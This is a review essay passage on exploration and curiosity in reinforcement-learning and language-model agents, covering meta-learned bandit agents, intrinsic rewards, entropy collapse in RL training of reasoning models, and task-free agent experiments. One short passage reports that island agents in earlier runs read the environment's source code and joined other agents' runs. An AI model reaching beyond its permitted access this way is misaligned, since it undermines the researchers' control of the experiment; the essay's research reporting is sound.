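The trained agent beat Thompson sampling when tasks recurred, but its score fell almost to zero when every attempt brought a new task. With 30 attempts per task, cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to 32 also reduced its bandit score from 0.704 to −0.052. A 256-token memory did at least as well as the longest one, scoring 0.792. In the gridworld, where each attempt takes up more memory, the agent scored only 0.120 with 256 tokens.

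Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without recurring tasks or memory, but they infer this mainly from scores, which can't fully support it. If every attempt brings a new task, nothing the agent learns can help it later, so it will score about zero whether it explores or not. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero. An agent with a very short memory is in a similar position because it forgets what it finds. The low scores show that exploration had become useless, which would explain why an agent didn't learn to explore, but they don't directly show that the agent stopped exploring.

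The record of where agents went in one grid is more direct evidence. During the first three attempts, they spent 85% of their time on the starting square and the one below it, and 9.1% in holes. From the eighth attempt on, they spent 73% of their time on those two squares and 0.2% in holes, and they had begun to reach the goal. The agents seem to have moved outwards gradually, remembering where the holes were. But some agents never found the goal, others wasted their time walking into walls, and some found a goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

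Long-horizon credit assignment mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts had expected. They trained some agents to maximize reward only on the current attempt, and in the bandit task these agents still explored about as well as the others. By the arithmetic above, an agent with such a short horizon should never try an arm that looks worse. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a language model's estimates vary almost randomly with the details of its record, so an arm whose value is uncertain sometimes gets the highest estimate. This would be a rough form of Thompson sampling. The agents' choices did start out close to random and settle with experience, as this explanation predicts, but Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof. In the gridworld, where a discovery can take many steps, training agents to maximize reward only on the current attempt lowered the score from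 0.670 to 0.408.

If they are right about the bandit, some of that exploration came from noise in the agent's estimates rather than from seeking information. That noise is enough to find the best of three arms, but it fades as the agent becomes more certain, so it gives less assurance that an agent will keep exploring.

Some of the exploration also came from outside the agent. Rentschler and Roberts trained it on records of uniformly random actions, so it never had to discover that an unfamiliar action might earn a reward. Before each test, they filled its memory with the results of more random actions. They don't specify whether these came from the task the agent was about to face. If they did, the agent started with information about the task that it hadn't gathered itself. An agent that has to collect its own training data could settle into a poor habit before it found out that exploring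 leads to more reward. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title does, that an agent can learn when to explore if its training data already cover the alternatives.

More recent work suggests that the effect isn't limited to such small tasks. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that keeps a detailed memory of the current attempt and a summary of each earlier one. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, the agent moved into new regions over ten attempts and retraced its old paths less often. This is a less direct test of what task rewards can do alone, because they trained the agent with PPO, an algorithm that developers often combine with a small bonus for varied actions.

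### Why limited agents may still need a drive

Even when exploration would help, an agent may be unable to calculate how much. In the two-armed example with ten pulls, the agent has to consider only 55 possible records of wins and losses. With ten unknown arms and a hundred pulls, there are more than 10²². Mathematicians have found shortcuts for some bandit problems, but *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes the general problem of exploring optimally as intractable. An agent that can't do the calculation could rely on a built-in drive instead.

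Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the drives that would most help a limited agent. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which measures how well its whole life went, from the reward it learns from. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring an animal has in nature, and they measured it in their simulations by the amount of food an agent ate. They searched through many reward functions to see whether any would lead an agent to eat more than the obvious one, which rewards only eating.

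In one simulation, a bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid that consists of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without going there. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird learns a model of the grid and always follows the plan that looks best under this model. But the model predicts what comes next without using earlier observations, so it can't take into account that the bird has just found a corridor empty.

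Each candidate reward combined two terms, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. If the bird last took an action in its current situation *c* steps ago, taking it again earned 1 − 1/*c*, multiplied by a weight. The search set the weights for both terms.

| What the bird gets rewards for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
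| Eating (weight 0.147) and actions not taken recently (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird with a reward only for eating got stuck, because its model led it to expect food where it had found food before. Even random movement worked far better. Under the best combination of rewards, an action the bird hadn't taken for ten steps earned 0.89 points, about six times as much as a worm. This made the bird search the corridors systematically and find hundreds of worms.

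In another simulation, an agent could eat only by opening a closed box and grabbing the food at the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box (−0.01 points) than otherwise (−0.05). The agent therefore played with the empty boxes and learned how to reach them, so it was ready when the food arrived. Under some of the other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

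Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that fully understood its world would do best by aiming directly at having descendants. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would probably have needed no extra reward. If so, the case for a built-in drive weakens as agents remember and plan better. Rentschler and Roberts' agent, with its long record, is a small step in that direction.

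The search was also heavily guided. In the bird simulation, it adjusted only how much to reward eating and how much to reward actions not taken recently, and the researchers had picked both because they expected them to matter. The result is good evidence that a drive to explore can help a limited agent a great deal, but it doesn't show that evolution, or a less guided search, would produce this drive.

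The two groups also disagree about animals. Rentschler and Roberts write that exploration has no clear biological mechanism that directly rewards it in the way that hunger rewards eating. Singh and colleagues review older experiments that suggest otherwise. Hungry rats sometimes preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The chance to explore kept its appeal without being paired with food, whereas a signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it. These findings and the zona incerta experiments described earlier make it likely that evolution built in at least part of animals' interest in new things.

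### "Reward is enough"

Satinder Singh later wrote *Reward is enough* (2021) with David Silver, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, which can look like the opposite argument. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues summarise the earlier paper as claiming that maximising reward is sufficient to underpin all intelligence, natural and artificial. An agent would then develop curiosity, like its other abilities, because it needs curiosity to get reward.

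Sutton gives a more modest reading in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021): "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." The reward specifies what the agent should achieve, but the agent still needs ways to achieve it, such as building a model of the world. On this reading, the hypothesis is compatible with the bird simulation. The number of worms defines the problem, and the bonus for trying neglected actions is part of the solution. So a designer can accept that reward is enough and still add a drive to explore if the agent would otherwise get stuck.

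Sutton also contrasts maximising reward with homeostasis, in which an agent tries to bring errors down to zero. The agent with the energy meter, described earlier, could rest once it reached its set point. A reward maximiser has no such resting point and will keep looking for improvements as long as it expects the search to increase its reward. How long that is depends on the task and the world, and the most serious objection arises from this dependence.

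### The argument from boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He accepts that any agent with a goal has to divide its time between looking for better methods and using the best one it has, but he denies that this gives it anything like human boredom.

His example is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of resources into finding efficient ways to make them. As the search produced smaller and smaller improvements, the agent would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, using the best method it had found. It would continue for as long as it could, because nothing in its goal penalizes repetition.

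Yudkowsky argues that humans are different because they want novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have made our ancestors curious because exploring helped them survive, but we now enjoy new things whether or not they help us. The box simulation contains a simple version of this change. The search favoured opening boxes because it led to food later, but the agent got a reward for opening even empty ones.

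Yudkowsky also suggests that something is novel, roughly, if there is something to learn from it that earlier insights don't cover. He wouldn't count replaying a video game level with slightly different colours as new, and he thinks nobody should get bored with breathing or with changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. Roboticists use a similar idea when they reward learning progress to train robots, but Yudkowsky treats it as a value worth preserving.

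Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who lack this preference. They might spend their entire history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found, while machines without consciousness looked for a better one. The aliens would be enjoying themselves, so the example is partly about what makes a future worth having. One can accept the claim about what such agents would do without sharing his view that this would be a great loss.

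In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that humans are so different. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for the status. Someone replied that even these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Both are probably right about some people. Hanson's point counts against the idea that everyone needs a steady supply of new insights, but it has little bearing on the paperclip maker.

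Another commenter challenged the paperclip example. He argued that an efficient agent avoids repeating its searches while it still has a lot to explore, and that this amounts to boredom. In his view, the paperclip maker repeats itself only because it has finished searching. Boredom would then be useful to almost any agent, whatever its goal.

### Fixed worlds and changing ones

The commenter is right about the early stages of a search, but an agent can have good reason to stop long before it runs out of things to try. Suppose it has an endless supply of untried methods. Each pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and one trial reveals how much. If the best method so far pays *b*, a trial costs the agent *b* − ½ on average for that turn and improves each later turn by (1 − *b*)²/2 on average. With *n* turns left, the agent should stop searching once

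$$b \geq \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}+1}$$

With 10,000 turns, the agent looks for a method that gives a reward of about 0.990, which takes about 100 trials, or 1% of its time. With a million turns, it looks for a reward of about 0.999, which takes about 1,000 trials, or 0.1% of its time, and then repeats the method it found about 999,000 times. With a longer future, the agent searches for longer but spends a larger share of its time repeating one method, even though infinitely many methods remain untried.

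This result holds only if there is a limit to how good a method can be. Suppose instead that each turn of searching has a 1% chance of making the agent's current method 10% better, however good it already is. A turn of searching then raises the output of all later turns by 0.1% on average, which is worth the lost turn as long as more than about 1,000 turns remain. This agent would search until near the end and only then start production.

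So Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if improvements eventually run out. That is plausible for paperclips, because the laws of physics limit how many anyone can make from a ton of steel. It is less plausible for a task like proving new theorems, where the agent can't succeed twice with the same proof. But in that case novelty is part of the task, which someone has to assign.

A changing world also gives an agent a reason to keep exploring. Suppose someone replaces the unknown arm with a new one after every ten pulls. The agent can expect to gain 0.475 points by trying each new arm once, however many arms it has already tried. But if someone replaces the arm after every pull, trying it is never worthwhile, because what the agent learns is immediately out of date. To sustain exploration, the world has to change often enough to make old information unreliable but slowly enough for new information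 to be useful. This fits Rentschler and Roberts' finding that their agents gained most when each task lasted a while.

The bird's environment changes constantly in the simulation, because each new worm appears in a different place from the last. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent should usually stop exploring at some point, whereas this bird has to explore all its life. But it explores the same nine squares for 10,000 steps. It never knows which corridor the next worm is in, but once it has learned the layout, it has little left to learn that would still be useful a hundred worms later. This kind of change keeps an agent busy without necessarily making it more capable.

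The agent must also allow for change. If it believes the arms are fixed and gives up on the unknown arm after one failure, it won't notice when someone replaces that arm with one that always gives a reward. A built-in drive has an advantage here because it can work even when the agent's model is wrong. The bird had no good reason, based on its model, to check the other corridors, but the bird's preference for neglected actions made it check them anyway.

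The drive has to last to give this protection. Engineers sometimes add shaping rewards, temporary hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. Singh and colleagues note that their influence wears off as the agent learns, so these hints tend not to be useful in a changing world. In the version with the empty boxes, an agent with only a temporary interest in opening them might have given up before the food arrived.

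A designer also can't count on the world to keep changing. An agent with enough control over its surroundings may find it easier to stop changes than to keep checking for them, and the paperclip maker would presumably prefer a factory where the best method stays the best. An agent with no task, such as a language-model agent left running without instructions, has nothing to use information for, so the case for exploration without a drive doesn't apply to it.

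## Loss of variety when language models are trained by reinforcement

An agent that explores only to improve its score should stop once it would lose more than it gained by searching further. In practice, training can make an agent stop much earlier. The clearest current examples are language models that developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has made models much better at such problems, but it also tends to make each model's solutions more alike.

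### Measuring variety

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The entropy of this distribution is the average surprise of the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\ln \pi(v \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the text so far and π(*v*|*s*) is the probability that the next token is *v*. The entropy *H* is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.693 nats if two tokens are equally likely, and 1.386 nats if four are. The quantity $e^H$ converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens, here one, two and four.

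Researchers usually average the entropy over every position in the model's answers. They call it entropy collapse when this average falls to nearly zero early in training. It also happens outside maths. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time the agent had stopped exploring.

### How rewarding correct answers narrows a model

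In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model might write eight solutions to a problem. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and rescaling the result. It then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. It calculates no advantage for a solution the model didn't write, so training can't reward that solution.

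Suppose a problem has three solution paths. The model takes a familiar correct path 60% of the time, an unusual correct path 10% of the time and a wrong path 30% of the time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the update for a simplified model that stores a separate score for each option:

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

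The score *z* determines the probability of path *a*, *A* is that path's advantage, and η is the size of the training step. The average reward is 0.7 at first, so both correct paths have an advantage of 0.3. But the familiar path's score rises six times as much, because the model takes that path six times as often. The table uses an unrealistically large η of 5 and leaves out the rescaling.

| Updates | Familiar correct path | Unusual correct path | Wrong path | Entropy (nats) |
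|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.898 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 | 90.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 0.371 |
| 5 | 94.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.255 |

Training raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 98%, but the unusual path loses more than half of its probability even though it always leads to the right answer. At first, the path appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight solutions. After five updates, it appears in only 28%. If that path would also have solved harder problems, the model's samples are now less likely to reveal this.

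Cui and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, entropy falls whenever the options that gain score tend to be those that are already probable, a tendency they measure with a covariance. Rewarding a rare option can raise entropy. For example, if the path with 60% probability were the wrong one, the first small update would raise it. Entropy collapses in practice because the paths models already prefer are usually more likely to be right, at least on easier problems.

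### Entropy and the performance ceiling

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths or coding problems without doing anything to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps used up 73% of the entropy that the models lost and brought 76% of the improvement in performance. They found that a simple curve fitted the relation between performance *R* and entropy *H*:

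$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. If *a* were 10 and *b* were 60, a model would score 32.8 at an entropy of 1 nat and 48.9 at 0.1 nats. It would score 50 with no entropy left, so further training could add only about one point. After fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps for the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted performance over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

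This result doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. Performance rises and entropy falls as training goes on, so a smooth curve could connect them even if something else caused both changes. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since training with other models or with data from outside the model has produced different patterns. They also found no clear relation between entropy and performance when they controlled entropy themselves.

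Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give stronger reasons for doubt. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six methods, and the methods that kept more entropy didn't consistently produce more accurate models. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the smaller model trained with it still improved from 48.6% to 61.0% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, when it gave one answer to each.

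They argue that average entropy mixes up several kinds of variety. Failed solutions generally had higher entropy than successful ones, so entropy can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes. It can also fall because the model settles on one wording of the same argument, and neither change is much of a loss.

The loss of different ways to reach a correct answer matters more. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, using the same $e^H$ as above. This number fell in every trained model for which they report it, although the decreases ranged from 0.1% to 16.3%. GTPO caused the largest decrease. After GTPO training, the smaller model got the answer on the first try more often, but it solved fewer MATH500 problems when it had 64 attempts at each (85.6%, compared with 92.8% before training).

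These results come from a single run of each method on one family of models, so they don't show how common the trade-off is. They suggest that a developer who monitors only average entropy could miss the trade-off, or worry about a harmless drop in entropy.

### Entropy bonuses and clipping rules

The oldest remedy adds a reward for entropy. Cui and colleagues found its weight hard to adjust. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy but made performance worse.

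An entropy bonus also rewards uncertainty whichever token the model then picks, so a lucky discovery and a mistake can earn the same bonus. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes a more limited version that adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. It reports that entropy tends to be high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when the model checks its own work.

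Another remedy changes the clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. A common rule stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. This hardly restricts a token at a probability of 0.9, but it holds one at 0.01 to about 0.012. A variant called clip-higher raises the limit to 1.28 times. Over ten updates, the rare token could then reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

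Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens from among those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, which make up 0.2% of all tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion one. The table shows average scores on maths benchmarks. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

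| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Yu and colleagues, 3B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 23.4 | 35.7 |

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, both methods beat GRPO, and by more in the larger model. But in the later test, KL-Cov did worse than GRPO in the smaller model and better in the larger one, while Clip-Cov did the reverse. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so getting a few more right can change the average by several points. On MATH500, a much larger benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% with KL-Cov and 71.8% with GRPO.

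The Clip-Cov score for that model also comes from a checkpoint saved just before training failed. Over the next 400 steps, the model's accuracy on the MATH500 problems that Yu and colleagues were tracking fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, as its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Yu and colleagues suggest that once nearly all the answers were wrong, their rewards differed little, which left the model little to learn from. *Back to Basics* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that KL-Cov is very sensitive to its settings.

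Clip-higher has had mixed results too. Cui and colleagues saw early gains that levelled off and then declined. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) experimented with agents that operate phones, use tools, write code and tidy a simulated house. They left clip-higher out because they found it "broadly harmful" in all four settings.

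*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that performance can improve without any fall in entropy. Its method lets developers set a schedule for entropy in advance, but they still have to know which schedule is best.

### Curiosity bonuses

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, reward a model for writing answers that it finds improbable. The bonus for an answer *o* with *T* tokens is its average surprise per token:

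$$B(o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where *q* is the question. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that a strange wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1 and the cap is a third, an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.33 and an unusual wrong one still gets −0.67 at best. A wrong answer that the model was confident about gets close to the full −1. The bonus thus favours unusual successes and is hardest on confident mistakes.

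With this bonus, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 50.6% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for GRPO alone. A second version works with PPO, which uses a component called a critic to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. Dai and colleagues trained several critics on different samples of the data and rewarded the model for steps where the critics' estimates differed. With 16 critics the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while with two it barely changed.

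The gain depended on removing the bonus later in training. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the model scored 48.2%, the same as without it. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then cut it abruptly. This makes sense for improving the final score, but it leaves the model with no reward for trying anything unusual in the last part of training. The bonus temporarily helps the model learn the task but does not give it a lasting drive against stagnation.

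As a useful side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary GRPO, this difference gradually disappeared. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that confidence was less reliable in models with more severe entropy collapse.

Measuring novelty from outside the model has proved harder. Dai and colleagues first tried grouping answers and rewarding those in rarely visited groups, but most answers fell into the same few groups. Szot and colleagues found that random network distillation, described earlier, did worse than plain GRPO on coding tasks.

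Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that adding a novelty bonus directly to ordinary training made the model's answers more varied, but slightly reduced its maths accuracy and damaged its general knowledge. The reward depends only on maths answers, so it doesn't penalise the model for forgetting other things. When they gave the bonus to wrong answers too, training became unstable because the model could earn it by writing novel nonsense, much as a curiosity-driven agent can earn reward by watching a noisy television.

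They therefore use two copies of the model. One, the explorer, gets a bonus for answers that are both novel and correct. They filter its solutions and use at most 500 per round to teach the other copy, the student, which then trains with a reward for correctness alone. In tests with three small models, the student did better than a model given ordinary training, even when that training ran for four times as many steps. The student benefits from the explorer's discoveries without ever being rewarded for exploring, so the method is not a way to make the final model curious.

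*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to correct answers but measures novelty against a frozen earlier copy of the model, so the standard doesn't shift with every update. The drawback is that an approach the earlier copy rarely used still counts as novel after the current model has adopted it.

Szot and colleagues' own method adds randomness to the model's strategies rather than to its actions, because extra randomness in a phone agent's actions may just make it tap different spots on the same button. The model first writes a short strategy, with more randomness than usual, and then acts on it with less. It also reads strategies from earlier attempts and tries to come up with different ones. On the coding tasks, the original model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best comparison method ended with a success rate of 64%, while theirs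 reached 73%. Their model must therefore have learned to solve some problems that the original did not solve in any of its 2,048 attempts.

### Whether varied samples amount to curiosity

The methods above mostly try to vary what a model writes or does during training. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that this isn't enough to make a model curious. Their co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose early work on rewarding prediction error is discussed above. The paper gives the example of an agent studying a new material. The agent could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, or work out which experiment would best tell them apart and run it first. Both approaches produce variety, but only in the second does the agent choose its actions for what it expects to learn.

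They set out four requirements for a curious agent and suggest a test for each.

| The agent must | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before it acts and compare it with the result |
| Improve those predictions from what it observes now | See whether its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
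| Choose actions for what it expects to learn | Offer equally useful actions, see if it prefers the informative one, then switch off the curiosity signal and see if the preference disappears |
| Keep what it has learned | Clear its current context and test it again, then also wipe its stored memory, which should remove the improvement |

For open-ended research, they add that the agent must also choose its own questions.

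By this standard, CDE's perplexity bonus fails the first requirement, because it measures only how low a probability the model assigns to its own text and doesn't involve predicting anything else. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't affect the gains in accuracy. An agent that saves notes about past failures also falls short if it never chooses actions in order to improve its predictions.

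Amayuelas and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents can encounter information without learning from it. The paper describes tests with solutions planted where agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in 37–50%. In over 90% of attempts in AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

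The gap is large but has more than one possible explanation. An agent might ignore a ready-made solution because it failed to grasp its importance, or because its training discouraged shortcuts that look like cheating. The tests also measure whether agents use a surprising discovery, not whether they look for one. Engländer and colleagues found that the tools, the amount of computation and the training data all affected the result, so the behaviour isn't fixed. Even with the best combination, agents ignored the solutions in most trials.

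A language model arguably learns during a task, because its predictions improve as it reads more of the results. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet their first two requirements. But the model usually picks its actions to complete the task, and it loses the improvement when the text leaves its context. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, but normally before deployment, which is too early to help the agent learn from what it has just seen.

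Amayuelas and colleagues don't think the four requirements are out of reach. They cite WorldLLM, a system that keeps a written list of hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them as results come in and chooses actions using its prediction errors, without changing the language model's weights. People still define the kind of hypotheses it can consider, so it doesn't choose its own questions. They also allow that a model might do something similar in its internal computations, which nobody could see from its design. For such models, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity yet.

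## What language-model agents do without a task

The most direct way to find out whether capable agents stagnate is to give them no task and record what they do. Researchers have tried this with several language models, and most of the agents stayed busy. This doesn't settle the question, because a language model computes only in response to requests and is idle without them.

Every experiment that leaves a language-model agent without a task needs a loop, a program that sends the model another request whenever it stops. The agent's activity also depends on its prompt, which describes its situation, and on its training. The model has learned from human text how people behave in their free time, and its developer has then trained it further. A designer who programs the loop or writes "you are curious" into the prompt has already supplied a kind of drive.

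### Eighteen runs with no assigned task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could only think, save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who gave short answers. Its final message in each cycle became the starting point for the next.

None of the 18 agents idled. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent recalled how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, and wrote a program to test it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead and concluded that it could predict only the general kind of thing it would do. In the other seven runs, the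 agent philosophised about its own nature. One Claude Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models did the same kind of thing in all three runs. Part of this consistency may come from the settings, because Szeider ran all six models with very little randomness in their choice of words, which tends to make runs from the same prompt alike. But Grok had one of the lowest randomness settings and still produced all three patterns, so the settings can't fully explain the consistency.

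The prompt is a bigger problem. Each agent read in its prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and should choose proactively what to explore. An agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The operator sometimes reinforced the instruction to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it was to explore without guidance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what these models explore when told to than about whether they would explore without being told to.

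Szeider acknowledges that ten cycles may be too short to reveal longer-term changes. His setup included a warning for agents whose reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, but it rarely went off in runs of this length. He also didn't test whether the agents had gained any abilities by the end. The o3 agent couldn't run its program, so it looked for bugs by imagining what the program would do. It found four, but it never learned whether the algorithm worked.

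### Thirty hours on an island

In the most thorough experiment so far, *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, each alone, on a simulated island that could surprise them. The island had hills, platforms, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents spent 30 hours there, running on Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that normally helps people write software. Each agent controlled a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things, but it saw the island only as a text list of objects and their positions.

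Every hour, the researchers reset the island and restarted the model with an empty context, keeping only the files the agent had written. One file held a diary and another held techniques and beliefs about the island. The agents had no internet access. In earlier runs without this restriction, some had read the island's source code or come across other agents' runs and joined them, so the researchers blocked both.

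The agents found a lot to do with the little they had. They built towers, climbed, made pictures out of cubes, and used the ring as a basketball hoop and the rock as a bowling ball. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Some activities resembled experiments. One agent noticed that a block flew much higher if it threw the block while jumping, and suspected that the block picked up the speed of the agent's body. If so, a block thrown on the way down should rise less than one thrown from the ground. The agent tried this, and the block peaked at a height of 8.07, compared with 8.77 from the ground and 25.62 from a rising jump. The researchers hadn't known about this rule, because another AI system had added it while writing the island's code.

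The agents also repeated themselves, though seldom exactly. In 25 consecutive sessions, agent 12 drew a figure on the ground with the cubes. Each time it checked its list of earlier figures and chose a new one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Agent 9, which tested the throws, spent roughly the second half of its run in a similar way. Cloos and colleagues regard such repetition with variation as a sign of play. It is also borderline stagnation, since an agent that can already place twelve cubes accurately probably learns little from arranging them into a sailboat.

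Some agents also idled at times between activities, answering each request to continue with a single dot and taking no action. Cloos and colleagues call this "resting" because the agents often described it as a break.

### What the agents learned

To find out whether this activity had taught the agents anything, the researchers gave them four one-hour tests and compared their results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents with empty memory files.

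| Test | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | All built more than 4 blocks |

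If experience had no effect on the first test, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 4% of such comparisons. Most of the other results point the same way, so the agents very probably learned from their time on the island.

The model's weights never changed, so the agents could keep what they learned only in their files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting specific knowledge from those files. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, and throwing the rock hard makes more appear. When the researchers removed every mention of this from agent 2's files, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed about the same. When they removed the jumping throw from agent 1's files, that agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. The researchers selected the three agents they tested and ran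 each test five times, so the results show that notes can preserve a skill, but not how often they do.

Amayuelas and colleagues set four requirements for a curious agent, described in the previous section. The island agents clearly meet the fourth, which is to keep what they have learned when their context disappears and to lose it when someone wipes their memory. Nobody has tested whether they meet the third, which is to choose actions for what they expect to learn. The throw on the way down looks like such a choice, but an agent could also have tried it for variety.

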